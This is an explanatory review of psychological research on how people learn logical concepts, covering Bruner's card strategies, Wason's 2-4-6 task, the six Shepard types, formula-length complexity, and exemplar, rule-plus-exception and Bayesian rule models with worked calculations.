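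The strategy categories can also mislead, because a subject who uses some other strategy still gets put into one of them. In a pilot study, Lyle judged that 16 of 29 subjects used an approach missing from the list. They collected positive cards and looked for what the cards had in common, without changing the focus card systematically. Under Bruner's definitions, they would probably have counted as scanners. Lyle's remedy was to ask subjects afterwards how they had chosen their cards, which helps only if people can describe what they did.

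### Negative examples and "or" rules

In the 81-card task, a positive first card cuts the 255 possible conjunctions to the 15 that fit it, while a negative first card eliminates only the 15 that fit it and leaves 240. People may therefore learn more from positive cards simply because those cards give more information, so a fair test of how well people use negative cards has to equalise the information from the two kinds.

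In 1953, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave people sets of positive or negative examples. Each set was enough to determine a conjunction, but people found the rule less often from the negative sets. Snow (1967), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Thinking in Children*, credits them with first pointing out the preference for positive examples, and reports Bruner's suggestion that this preference explains why adults struggle with "or".

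For "or" rules, a negative card eliminates more rules than a positive card does. If a rule can name at most one value of each attribute, there are again 255 possible rules. A positive card leaves 175 of them, and a negative card leaves 80. The efficient method is to start from a negative card and change one attribute at a time. If a card with one green square and one border is not a member, but a card with one red square and one border is, then red is part of the rule.

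Adults mostly kept using the methods that work for "and" rules. Snow lists several of the resulting mistakes from *A Study of Thinking*, including the "common element fallacy", in which the subject proposes whatever all the positive cards share as the rule. If the rule is "red or circle", someone who has seen a red cross and two red squares will propose "red" and won't expect a green circle to be a positive example.

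Some of the extra difficulty of "or" rules would affect even a perfect reasoner. If changing a green figure to black gets a "no", red could still be in the rule, so with three values per attribute the one-at-a-time method can take eight choices instead of four. But in a 1964 experiment by Conant and Trabasso, which McGlynn reviews, "or" rules were still harder than "and" rules when the information was equal. Subjects were slower to learn to pick negative cards for "or" than positive cards for "and", and more of their choices for "or" were redundant.

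Snow asked whether this comes from experience. Her 97 subjects were between five and thirteen years old and sorted small decks of cards into members and non-members, choosing the order themselves. Each child had two "and" rules and two "or" rules built from the same attributes. If people learn to favour "and" from language and schooling, the gap should widen with age. "Or" produced more errors at every age, and the gap did not widen significantly. The children's first choices are also informative:

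| | First card positive | First card negative |
|---|---|---|
| "and" rules | 180 | 14 |
| "or" rules | 111 | 83 |

For "or" groupings, a negative card is the better first choice. The eight- and eleven-year-olds chose one only 22 times out of 80, while the other age groups did so about half the time. Snow concluded that "and" groupings are in some way more natural, but recognised that the study cannot rule out learning before the age of five. The gap was smallest in the youngest group.

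Other researchers compared more kinds of rule. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin developed numerical scores for focusing and scanning, and McGlynn, his student, used them with pairs who worked through three problems each. The cards had six attributes with two values each. The five types of rule came out in the same order of difficulty on all five measures, which included the number of cards chosen and the time taken:

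| Order | Type of rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| easiest | conjunction | red and round |
| 2 | conjunctive absence | neither red nor round |
| 3 | exclusion | red but not round |
| 4 | biconditional | both red and round, or neither |
| hardest | exclusive disjunction | red or round, but not both |

McGlynn points out that, with two-valued attributes, the second and third types are equivalent to conjunctions, since "neither red nor round" means "blue and square". The last two types are also equivalent to each other, since "red or round, but not both" picks out the same cards as "both red and square, or neither". Logic therefore accounts for only two levels of difficulty here, and any further differences must come from how the subjects thought about the rules, or from chance. The pairs focused and scanned less on exclusive disjunctions than on conjunctions, which suggests that they had no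 good method for exclusive disjunctions. Feldman later explained why some rules are harder than others by the length of their shortest formulas.

### Looking for cases that fit

Successive scanning has a weakness that the card task tends to hide. If the rule is "red figures" and the subject guesses "red circles", all nine cards that fit the guess also fit the rule, so testing only red circles will never expose the mistake. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, points out that the other 18 red cards on the table may remind the subject of the alternative, and his own experiment removed that reminder.

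Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule. They tried to discover it by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each, and he told them whether each set conformed. They were to announce a rule only when highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but 2, 4, 6 suggests a more specific one, such as "numbers increasing by two", and infinitely many sets fit such a guess.

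Six students announced the correct rule first time, 22 announced a wrong one and one never announced any. The two main groups had gone about the task differently:

| Before the first announcement | Correct (6 students) | Wrong (22 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sets tried | 8.0 | 3.7 |
| Sets that broke the student's own stated reasons, for each set that fitted them | 1.79 | 0.24 |
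| Share of sets that did not conform to the rule | 21% | 4% |

One successful student began with even numbers increasing by two, then tried 2, 6, 10, then 6, 4, 2, then 2, 6, 8, and eventually 1, 17, 23. In 18 of the 22 wrong cases, by contrast, the rule a student announced included the reason they had given for their first set.

Only a set that breaks the guess and still gets a "yes" can refute a guess that is too narrow. If a student believes the rule is "increasing by two", the set 1, 17, 23 can refute that guess, but 6, 4, 2 cannot, because the guess already predicts a "no". After a wrong announcement, just over half of the next sets still fitted the rule that Wason had just rejected. Ten of the 22 students got the rule right at their second attempt, but nine announced at least one more wrong rule.

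Wason read the results as a failure to test beliefs, and compared the task to scientific research, where nobody can tell the researcher whether a conclusion is correct. Critics objected that the example misled the students. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that choosing cases that fit one's guess need not be an attempt to confirm it. Such a test can refute a guess that is too broad. If the rule were "increasing by two" and the guess "any increasing numbers", then 1, 5, 9 would fit the guess and get a "no". In Wason's task the guess was narrower than the rule, so every such test got a "yes". The experiment shows that testing only cases that fit one's guess can fail badly, and that most of these students did not notice the danger. How much harm the habit does elsewhere depends on how often people's guesses are too narrow.

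Three of the students announced the same rule again in different words. One first proposed that "the central figure is the mean of the two external ones", then that the third number equals the second plus the difference between the first two. Both describe the same concept, at least for increasing numbers. Wason thought that such students believed they had changed the rule when they had changed only its description.

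### Whether people sort by the rule they state

Because people's accounts of their own rules may be unreliable, the psychologist Marvin Levine looked for a way to identify a person's rule without asking. In his experiments of the 1960s, subjects saw two letters that differed in four two-valued attributes, such as colour and size, and had to learn which one was correct. Only eight simple rules were possible. After a trial with feedback, Levine gave four "blank" trials without feedback, arranged so that each of the eight rules would produce a different pattern of choices. Four choices can form 16 patterns, so a person answering at random would match some rule half the time. More than nine in ten of the subjects' patterns matched a rule. Subjects nearly always kept their rule after hearing "right" and changed it after hearing "wrong".

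The method requires knowing the possible rules in advance, and it can identify only the rule behind a subject's current answers. Hislop cites a later finding by Levine that subjects kept getting faster after their last error, as they would if they were still narrowing down several candidate rules.

Researchers had suspected since at least 1920 that people can use a rule before they can state it. That year, Clark Hull reported that subjects could match nonsense syllables to Chinese characters before they could say what the matching characters had in common. But such experiments usually asked only a few questions at the end, and a subject might have been following a different rule that gave mostly right answers. In 1962 William Verplanck asked for a rule on every trial, and found that people sorted better than their stated rules predicted and sometimes contradicted them. Dulany and O'Connell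 repeated the experiment and concluded that the gap arose because nearly half the cards were ambiguous and Verplanck's calculation left out lucky guesses. Once they corrected for this, the gap was no longer significant.

Hislop's experiments compared people who sorted each card and then stated their rule with people who stated the rule first. For each group, Hislop estimated how many cards the stated rules would have sorted correctly:

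| Cards | Order | Sorted correctly | Predicted from stated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain shapes, seven possible attributes | sort, then state | 71.8% | 71.9% |
| plain shapes, seven possible attributes | state, then sort | 54.7% | 53.6% |
| cartoon animals | sort, then state | 60.1% | 52.9% |
| cartoon animals | state, then sort | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| paintings | sort, then describe | 75.7% | 58.1% |
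| paintings | describe, then sort | 65.7% | 51.2% |

With plain shapes, where the rule was whether the card showed a square, subjects' stated rules matched their sorting. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because subjects who solved the problem sorted at chance until they found the rule and perfectly afterwards, which left little opportunity to detect a rule they used but did not state.

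The cartoon cards were harder to describe, and the rule was whether a card showed two or more animals of the same species. Nobody fully solved it, but people who sorted each card before stating a rule did better than chance and better than their stated rules predicted. They seem to have made up some rules to fit the card they had just placed. The gap between their sorting and the rules' predictions was only seven points, with ten people in the group, and Hislop estimated the predictions by applying each rule to just the next card. Subjects may also have stated a narrower rule than the one they used, such as "pigs" when they were sorting by "farm animals". Hislop had checked for this in earlier experiments by counting only cards that showed whatever the rule mentioned, and the gap shrank but remained.

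The gap was much larger for the paintings. Hislop told these subjects which artists belonged in each category and asked them to describe the style that decided each placement. Two judges then used the descriptions to sort other paintings. The judges did little better than chance, although the subjects were right about three times in four.

Stating the rule first also made people worse at the harder tasks. With the plain shapes, those who solved the problem made their last error at trial 17 on average if they sorted first, and at trial 68 if they stated a rule first. Hislop's explanation is that having to state a rule pushes people into something like successive scanning, while people who sort first compare the new card with cards they remember and can rule out several attributes at once. In a follow-up experiment, 37.5% of the cards were repeats. Solvers who sorted first estimated 23%, and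 solvers who stated a rule first estimated 6%, so those who sorted first had apparently paid more attention to individual cards.

With the paintings, the people who described first did as well as the others on trials that required no description, so they had learned as much but could not use what they had learned while trying to put it into words. Hislop also asked twenty people to sort pictures of household objects into "tables and chairs" and "everything else", and to describe how they told the two groups apart. They sorted the pictures perfectly but, to their surprise and frustration, could not explain how.

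## Experiments on which concepts people find hard

### Six ways to split eight objects

The five rules that McGlynn compared all concern two attributes. In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published a study of concepts with three attributes. They used eight objects that differed in properties such as shape, colour and size, and each concept had four members and four non-members.

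There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but many of them differ only in which attribute does which job. "Red", "blue" and "large" all come down to checking one attribute. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, explain that the 70 reduce to six types:

| Type | Example | How many of the 70 |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 6 |
| II | red or round, but not both | 6 |
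| III | large red objects and small round objects | 24 |
| IV | at least two of red, round and large | 8 |
| V | red, but with the small blue square in place of the small red square | 24 |
| VI | none, or exactly two, of red, round and large | 2 |

Types III, IV and V are all close to "red". In each example, one blue object replaces the small red square. The blue object is small and round in Type III, large and round in Type IV, and small and square in Type V.

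In one version of the experiment, people saw the objects one at a time, guessed whether each belonged, and heard the answer. They continued until they had classified the whole set correctly four times in a row. In two other versions, they saw all eight labelled objects together, and had to remember the concept and state a rule for it. The order of difficulty was much the same in all three versions. Type I was easiest, followed by Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and then Type VI.

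Type II was surprisingly easy. If people learn by generalising from each object to similar ones, a concept should be easy when its members resemble each other. The number of pairs of members that differ in only one attribute is four in Type I, three in Types III and IV, two in Types II and V, and zero in Type VI. By that count Type II should be harder than Types III and IV, but people learned it faster. Shepard and his colleagues suggested that people work out which attributes matter and stop attending to the others. In a Type II concept such as "red or round, but not both", size is irrelevant, whereas Types III, IV and V require all three attributes.

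### Formula length and the amoeba experiments

Feldman noticed that his formulas for the six types have lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 literals, which match this order exactly. Ulric Neisser and Paul Weene had suggested in 1962 that formula length determines difficulty, but according to Feldman nobody had followed up on the idea. Six types are too few for a serious test, since many measures could put them in the right order.

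Feldman therefore tested all 41 types of concept that have three or four attributes and two to four members. They fall into six families, each with a fixed number of attributes and members. The original six types form one family.

The objects were drawings of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Feldman told his subjects that each concept was a new species. The upper half of a screen showed all the examples of the species, and the lower half showed all the other amoebas. This display stayed up for five seconds per object in the smaller set, or 10 to 20 seconds in total. Then the subjects saw every amoeba again, one at a time in random order, and said whether it belonged to the species. The six groups had between 20 and 57 subjects, and each group saw only one family.

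Feldman tested most concepts in two versions. In the "Up" version the smaller set of objects was the species, and in the "Down" version the larger set was. He calls this difference "parity". Parity doesn't affect Boolean complexity, because a formula for the non-members is as short as a formula for the members. Concepts in the original family have four members and four non-members, so they have only one version. Counting both versions of the others, there were 76 concepts in all.

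Scores fell as complexity rose, and Up versions were easier than Down versions by a roughly constant amount. Complexity and parity together explained about half of the variance in scores across concepts. Within single families, complexity explained between 37% and 98% of the variance, but the smallest families have only three types, so a close fit there means little.

Feldman used parity to explain why people learn "and" rules more easily than "or" rules. If objects are either red or blue and either round or square, there are four kinds. "Red and round" has one member and three non-members. "Red or round" has three members and one non-member, the blue square. Both concepts have a complexity of 2 and split the objects one against three, but with the labels reversed. On this reading, people learn "and" rules more easily because they do better when the smaller set is labeled positive, not because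 they prefer "and" itself.

This connects two findings but does not explain the parity effect. Subjects saw every object with its label, so the advantage cannot come from positive examples giving more information. People may mainly study the half of the screen headed "Examples". In a Down version with four attributes, that half could hold 14 amoebas, and people had 10 seconds to study it.

*The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, a 2013 review by Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, attributes almost 20% of the variance to parity. That leaves about 30% for formula length, much less than the headline figure.

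The ordering within families has held up better. The psychologist Ronaldo Vigo later collected data from students at Ohio University, using drawings of flasks and allotting study time more evenly. Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, compared these results with Feldman's lengths and found a rank correlation between 0.79 and 1 in all six families, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly.

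### Which formula is the shortest?

Several critics pointed out that Feldman's formulas were not all minimal. Among the original six types, his shortcuts missed the four-literal formula for Type III and the five-literal one for Type IV, "(red and (round or large)) or (round and large)".

| Type | Feldman's length | Shortest formula | Shortest with a symbol for "exclusive or" | Mental models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
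| I | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 3 | 4 |

With the corrected lengths, Type II should be no easier than Type III, and Types III, IV and V should differ in difficulty. Shepard and his colleagues found that Type II was easier than Type III, and that Types III, IV and V were about equally hard. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report that the corrected lengths also predict difficulty much less well across the full set of 76 concepts.

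They also ask why formulas may use "and", "or" and "not" but not "exclusive or". If "exclusive or" were allowed, Type V could be written as "red, or else small and square, but not both", and Type VI as two exclusive ors in a row. The formula for Type VI, which people find hardest, would then be shorter than those for Types III and IV. So how well formula length predicts difficulty depends on which symbols are allowed, and logic alone doesn't determine which ones to allow.

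If formula length determines difficulty, the rules people find hard are evidence of which logical operations they treat as basic. For example, if "exclusive or" were basic, rules that use it should be about as easy as rules that use "or". Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, taught people over 100 rules, including some that depend on the other objects in a set, and looked for the basic operations that best predicted how people learned them. The best-fitting collection had more connectives than strictly necessary, along with ways of saying "every object" and "some object".

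That result depends on the model of the learner as well as the choice of operations. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) uses the same data and suggests that inference over logical rules may not fully explain people's performance, which was well above chance but far from perfect. Researchers have also given language models this kind of task, for example in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025).

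### Rivals to formula length

Other researchers predict a concept's difficulty without using formulas. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, for example, count mental models. On their theory, people represent each possible kind of member separately, then merge possibilities when an attribute makes no difference. For "red and round", the large and small red round objects merge into a single model. For "at least two of red, round and large", three models remain ("red round", "red large" and "round large"). The more models people must keep in mind, the harder the concept should be.

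Feldman's own replacement, algebraic complexity (2006), breaks a concept into simpler component rules and takes a weighted average of their complexity. Vigo's structural invariance (2009) depends on the number of members and on how often a member stays in the concept when one of its attributes changes. In "red or round, but not both", changing a member's size never removes it from the concept, but changing its colour or shape always does.

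On Feldman's 76 concepts, mental models explain 57% of the variance, algebraic complexity about 50% and structural invariance about 42%. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird developed the mental-model account, and its lead over algebraic complexity is modest. When they put both measures into one analysis, each explained some variance that the other did not. All three measures leave more than 40% unexplained. The order of the six types in Feldman's data also does not exactly match the original order, so no measure can fit both sets of results perfectly.

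All these percentages concern average scores. Kettner, Heinrich and colleagues, in *Reverse-Engineering of Boolean Concepts*, tested whether the measures could predict which concepts each person would get right. They used an experiment by Goodwin and Johnson-Laird with 28 students and nine concepts, and gave each student a difficulty threshold above which concepts counted as too hard. Predicting that everyone always succeeds was right 82.5% of the time. The best version of the mental-model account was right 87.6% of the time, which was not a significant improvement. The test had little power to separate the theories because most answers were correct and each person contributed only nine.

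### When the order changes

If Type II is easy because people can ignore an irrelevant attribute, it should become harder when attributes are difficult to attend to separately. People can easily attend to an object's shape and ignore its colour, but they find it much harder to attend to the hue of a colour patch and ignore its brightness and saturation.

Nosofsky and Palmeri tested this with 288 students, 48 for each type, using eight plain colours that differed in hue, brightness and saturation. The order of difficulty was now I, IV, III, V, II, VI. Type II was significantly harder than III and IV, but not V. Hue was harder to see in the paler colours, but Type II was still harder than Type IV when hue was the irrelevant attribute. People learned more slowly overall than in the earlier experiments with shapes, so another difference between the experiments could also have contributed to the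 change in order. But the new order is close to what the count of similar pairs predicts.

The Type II advantage is fragile even when people can separate the attributes. Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, argued that the classic objects, such as large black squares and small white triangles, are hardly different from showing people lists of 0s and 1s. He used patterned squares that differed in border, texture and the presence of a diagonal line:

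| Type | Correct during learning | Reached a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| I | 95% | 97% |
| II | 71% | 44% |
| IV | 72% | 26% |

Types II and IV were equally hard by the first measure, and the difference on the second was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, with five attributes, Kurtz compared the exclusive or with a concept whose members had most of five typical properties, as members of many everyday categories seem to. When he left out borderline objects, which had only three of the five, people learned the typical-properties concept more easily than the exclusive or. With only three attributes, six of the eight objects are borderline.

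*Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research* repeated the original six types online with 38 people per type, and again Type II was about as hard as Types III to V. People's comments suggested that some of them thought the rule kept changing. A later version of the experiment used the classic shapes and added questions to check that people understood the instructions. Types II and IV still had similar learning curves, but 73% of people mastered Type II and 56% mastered Type IV.

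Instructions may explain part of the disagreement. Pape and colleagues describe later experiments by Kurtz and others in which people told to look for rules tended to show a Type II advantage, while people given neutral instructions did not. Some people learned Type II very quickly and others slowly, so an average describes neither group well. Anyone who sees that two attributes must be considered together can solve Type II at once.

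Children and animals seem to be in the slower group. Pape and colleagues review one study in which children aged three, five and eight found Type II the hardest of Types I to IV, and another in which four rhesus monkeys found it harder than Types III to V. In *Pigeon category learning*, Navarro, Jani and Wasserman (2019) trained pigeons on all six types. The pigeons generally did poorly on Type II and showed no evidence of using rules.

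Pape and colleagues propose a measure that covers both orders. It adds up the uncertainty about the category, in bits, that remains when a learner knows none, one, two and all three of an object's attributes. One bit means that the two categories are equally likely. For "red or round, but not both", knowing one attribute leaves one bit. Knowing colour and shape leaves no uncertainty, but knowing size and either of the others still leaves one bit. A learner who can choose the best attributes has a total of 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. For a learner who cannot choose, the measure uses the average over all pairs of attributes, and the total is 1 + 1 + 0.67 + 0 = 2.67.

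| Learner | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chooses the best attributes | 1 | 2 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 3 |
| takes the average | 2 | 2.67 | 2.37 | 2.31 | 2.60 | 3 |

The first row gives the classic order and the second gives the order Nosofsky and Palmeri found with colours. The measure explains 83% of the variance in errors for the first and 97% for the second, but each figure is based on six points, and both orders were already known. A better test would be to teach people other concepts with attributes that are hard to separate. Nobody had checked the measure's predictions for these when the paper appeared.

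### How people describe what they have learned

Nearly all of these experiments measure whether people sort objects correctly. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird also asked people to say what they had learned, in the experiment that Kettner and colleagues later re-analysed. Three switches controlled a light, and each concept was the set of switch positions that turned it on. Students tried different settings, without taking notes, until they thought they understood. Then they wrote down in their own words which settings turned the light on.

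Only 2% of the descriptions were minimal formulas. Most listed alternatives joined by "or", as mental models would lead one to expect, and many used ideas that go beyond "and", "or" and "not". This table compares three of the descriptions, from this experiment and a follow-up, with the shortest formula for each:

| Description | Shortest formula | Literals |
|---|---|---|
| "switches one and two are in the same position" | (1 on and 2 on) or (1 off and 2 off) | 4 |
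| "the switches are all on or all off" | (1 on and 2 on and 3 on) or (1 off and 2 off and 3 off) | 6 |
| off if all the switches are to the right, otherwise on | 1 left or 2 left or 3 left | 3 |

Every theory that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird considered predicts that the concept in the second row should be difficult, but people found it easy because a single comparison, "all the same", replaces six literals in its description. Type VI would also be much simpler with switches, since it amounts to "an even number of switches are on".

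People can use these phrases because all the switches have the same two positions. An object's colour and shape can't be "the same", so with coloured shapes the learner has to spell out the combinations. This may be one reason why the order of difficulty differs between switches and visual properties, a difference that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird leave as an open question.

The description in the third row is a short rule list with one condition and a default. It starts from the cases where the light is off. Seven of the eight settings turn the light on, so the writer has described the smaller set, which turns a Down concept into an Up one. Kettner and colleagues went back through the descriptions to record whether each one started from the positive or the negative cases, and found that this information slightly improved their predictions.

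People's wording is not always clear. One participant wrote that the "sum of the switches" set to the right had to exceed two for the light to come on. With three switches, this means all three had to be set to the right, unless the participant was adding up the switches' numbers. Still, two judges who scored the descriptions independently gave almost the same scores.

A program that reported the shortest formula would therefore have given these people a rule they almost never wrote themselves. They might still have understood it, since reading a rule is a different task from writing one, and nobody had asked them to be brief. But the number of literals is a poor guide to how simple a rule seems to a person who has a word for the pattern.

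People can also misunderstand short formulas. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird gave people descriptions such as "It's red and it's square, or else it's red" and asked which objects fitted. Most people listed red squares and other red objects. But "or else" means that exactly one of the two parts is true. A red square makes both parts true, so it does not belong, and the concept is "red and not square". They suggest that people picture what makes each part true and forget what has to be false. When the researchers changed "square" to "green", so that the first part was impossible, people made fewer mistakes.

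Hislop's subjects could sort paintings by style much better than their descriptions would allow, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports a similar gap. People in that study learned to predict an AI system's decisions from explanations that varied in accuracy. Among those who saw fully correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 80% of the decisions. Only 12 of the 23 could state the system's rule, which concerned local peaks or troughs in the data. Nine stated a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Conversely, of the 17 people who stated the rule after seeing explanations that were 85% correct, nine predicted fewer than 80% of the decisions. Some of these mismatches may arise because short written answers are hard to score.

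### Puzzles and aliens

Recent experiments have tested concepts that a short formula can't define. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (2026) reports on 40 people in a laboratory and 220 online who had to work out abstract rules from examples and apply them to new cases. Performance varied widely between problems and was strongly related to the complexity of the rule. People who got a problem wrong often gave the same wrong answer, apparently because they had misread the examples in the same way.

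In *Learning a Doubly-Exponential Number of Concepts From Few Examples* (2025), Sucholutsky, Zhao and colleagues tested how much people could learn from four examples. They showed people four drawings of aliens and eight made-up words. Each word stood for a yes/no attribute, such as "the body is solid", and people had to work out its meaning from which aliens it applied to and which it didn't.

There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to mark four aliens yes or no. If a learner does not know whether a word means "solid" or "not solid", a pattern and its reverse are equally good evidence for both meanings, so only eight patterns are useful, and four well-chosen examples can teach eight words. Eight yes/no attributes combine into 2⁸ = 256 possible aliens, each of which the researchers count as a concept.

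This is a much weaker claim than saying that someone learned 256 separate rules, because anyone who knows the eight words can describe all 256 aliens with no further learning. Each "concept" is a full description of one kind of alien, whereas there are 2²⁵⁶ ways to sort the 256 aliens into members and non-members.

Of the 98 participants, 48 studied the words one at a time and wrote down what they thought each one meant. The other 50 went straight to the test, where they could see the four aliens with all their words. Everyone then chose the words that applied to 30 aliens, most of them new, without feedback. Those who had studied the words identified 65% of the meanings. They got all eight words right for 40% of the test aliens, compared with 20% for the others. Guessing would get all eight right once in 256 tries, so both groups had learned something, but the typical person was far from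 knowing all 256 combinations.

The word "yolm" applied to all four example aliens, so it had no negative example. It meant that the tip of the right antenna was solid, and 23 of the 48 people worked this out, although "every alien" fits the examples just as well. Sucholutsky and colleagues suggest that people expected the word to name the same sort of thing as the other seven, and to be worth teaching. Those expectations are an inductive bias, and here they ruled out "every alien", which would otherwise have required a negative example.

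## Computer models compared with human learners

Hislop's subjects, who sorted paintings well but described the styles badly, may have followed rules they could not put into words. Or they may have had no rules and compared each painting with ones they remembered. Psychologists test such ideas by writing each one as a computer program, giving it the examples that people saw, and checking how closely the program's answers match people's answers.

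In 1978 the psychologists Medin and Schaffer devised a set of nine objects that researchers have since used in dozens of these tests. The objects differ in four two-valued attributes, which appear here as colour, shape, size and pattern:

| Members | Non-members |
|---|---|
| red, round, large, striped | red, round, small, striped |
| red, square, large, striped | blue, round, large, striped |
| red, square, large, plain | blue, square, small, plain |
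| red, round, small, plain | blue, square, small, striped |
| blue, round, large, plain | |

No single attribute separates the two groups, but sorting by "red" alone puts seven of the nine objects in the right group, and so does sorting by "large" alone. The four attributes can be combined to make seven more objects, including a small plain red square. Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994) repeated the experiment in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, and people who had learned the nine objects classified this square as a member 56% of the time.

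### Remembered examples

Exemplar models assume that people store the examples themselves. On the account in *The generalized context model* (2012), a person's category of birds consists of individual birds that the person remembers. Robert Nosofsky published this model in 1986. It computes the similarity between a new object and a stored one as

similarity = e^(−c × total attention on the attributes that differ).

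Attention to the four attributes adds up to 1, and c sets how fast similarity falls. The probability that a person accepts the new object is its total similarity to the members divided by its total similarity to all nine objects.

Suppose attention is equal across dimensions and each difference halves the similarity. The small plain red square differs from the large plain red square only in size, so their similarity is 1/2. The small square's total similarity is 1.5 to the members and about 1.06 to the non-members, so the probability of a "yes" is 1.5/2.56, or 59%. Halving makes the arithmetic easy, but in practice researchers fit c and the attention weights to the data.

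If all the attention moves to colour and c stays the same, the probability rises to 77%, because four of the red objects are members and only one is not. If all the attention moves to size, the probability falls to 29%. A person who stores only examples can therefore sort almost as if following the rule "red" or the rule "large". Nosofsky and Johansen use this flexibility to argue that a single similarity-based system can explain many results that other researchers had taken as signs of rules.

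Kruschke's *ALCOVE* is a small neural network that learns which attributes to attend to. It has one unit for each training example. After each answer, it reduces its error by adjusting its attention to each attribute and the strength of the links between stored examples and categories. On a concept such as "red or round, but not both", it learns to ignore size, and it can reproduce the classic order of difficulty for the six types of concept. ALCOVE can shift attention between attributes but not to a combination of them, such as height plus width. People also tend to learn more slowly when the boundary between categories depends on such a combination.

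### A rule with exceptions

In RULEX, a model that Nosofsky and colleagues proposed in 1994, people form simple rules and memorise the occasional exceptions. Learning is partly random, so different people can end up with different rules. One person might settle on "red" and remember two exceptions, the large plain round blue object (a member) and the small striped round red one (a non-member). This person would accept the small plain red square, because it is red and matches neither exception. Another person might settle on "large", with two other exceptions, and reject the same square because it is small.

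On the exemplar account, each person is unsure about the object, while on the RULEX account, each person may be sure but people disagree. Both accounts can produce an average near 56%, so telling them apart requires each person's answers to all seven new objects. Someone who follows "red" and someone who follows "large" each accept three of the seven, but only one of those objects is the same. *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning* reports that RULEX and ALCOVE both predicted the averages extremely well, but each had trouble with some of the patterns in individuals' answers.

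### Typical members

By the time these models appeared, many psychologists had stopped explaining concepts as rules. Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues had shown in the 1970s that people find some members of a category more typical than others. A robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. If people used a definition of "bird", every bird would satisfy it equally, so it isn't obvious why some would seem better examples than others. Definitions of everyday concepts are also hard to find, as the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued. Prototype theory replaces the definition with a typical member, and an object belongs to the category to the extent that it resembles this prototype.

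In Medin and Schaffer's category, the prototype is the large plain round red object. Four of the five members differ from it in only one attribute. Learners never saw the prototype in training, but afterwards they classified it as a member 82% of the time, more often than they did four of the five members they had studied.

This does not show that people store a prototype, which may seem typical because it resembles many stored examples at once. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explores the idea that an object seems typical when its total similarity to the stored examples is high. Prototype models also predict that a category is easier to learn if a person can decide membership by adding up points for typical properties. Medin and Schwanenflugel found in 1981 that such categories could be harder to learn than closely matched ones where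 this method does not work.

People may also change their method with practice. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned to classify 14 objects with six attributes. A prototype model explained their early choices better than an exemplar model did, but the reverse was true for their later choices.

### Belief spread over many rules

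*A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) showed that strict rules can produce graded judgements if the learner is unsure which rule is right. The paper's model, Rational Rules, assigns a probability to every rule in disjunctive normal form and updates these probabilities as examples arrive.

A rule's probability before any examples, its prior, comes from a grammar, which is a set of steps for writing rules. Each step settles whether to add another clause, whether to add another literal, which attribute the literal concerns, or which value it requires. A long rule needs more of these choices to turn out in a particular way, so it has a lower prior. The model does not fix the chance of each choice in advance, but averages over all the possible chances. For "red", this gives 1/6 for using exactly one clause, 1/6 for exactly one literal, 1/4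 for colour and 1/2 for red:

1/6 × 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/288.

The paper's formula gives the rule "red" a prior of 1/288, although the paper prints half this value. The rule "(red and large) or (round and plain)" sorts all nine objects correctly, but its prior is only about 1 in 17 million, so "red" is 58,800 times as probable before any examples.

The second ingredient, the likelihood, measures how well a rule fits the examples. The model treats any example as a possible outlier, which a rule need not explain, and each example that a rule gets wrong multiplies the rule's probability by e^(−b). A higher b means that the learner puts more trust in the examples. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, the rule's probability after the examples, apart from a constant that is the same for every rule. "Red" gets two examples wrong and the longer rule gets none wrong:

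| Trust in the examples | Penalty on "red" | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|
| b = 1 | e^(−2) ≈ 0.14 | about 8,000 to 1 for "red" |
| b = 6 | e^(−12) ≈ 0.000006 | about 2.8 to 1 for the longer rule |

Goodman and colleagues estimated the posteriors by random sampling. At b = 6 they got 5.9% for the longer rule and 2.7% for "red", with the rest spread over many other rules. "Large" has the same length as "red" and also makes two errors, so these examples give no reason to prefer either one at any value of b.

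Seeing the same examples N times has the same effect as multiplying b by N. So with practice, the model moves from short rules that make some errors to longer ones that make none.

At b = 1, four one-literal rules hold most of the probability: "red" and "large" have 23.4% each, "plain" has 8.6% and "round" has 3.1%. Each gives a strict yes or no, but they disagree about most objects. The table shows how much of the four rules' combined probability favours accepting an object, next to the figure for the full model and what people did:

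| Object | Rules that accept it | Share of the four rules' probability | Full model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red, round, large, plain (new) | all four | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| red, square, large, striped (member) | "red", "large" | 80% | 81% | 78% |
| red, square, small, plain (new) | "red", "plain" | 55% | 57% | 56% |
| red, round, small, striped (non-member) | "red", "round" | 45% | 47% | 39% |
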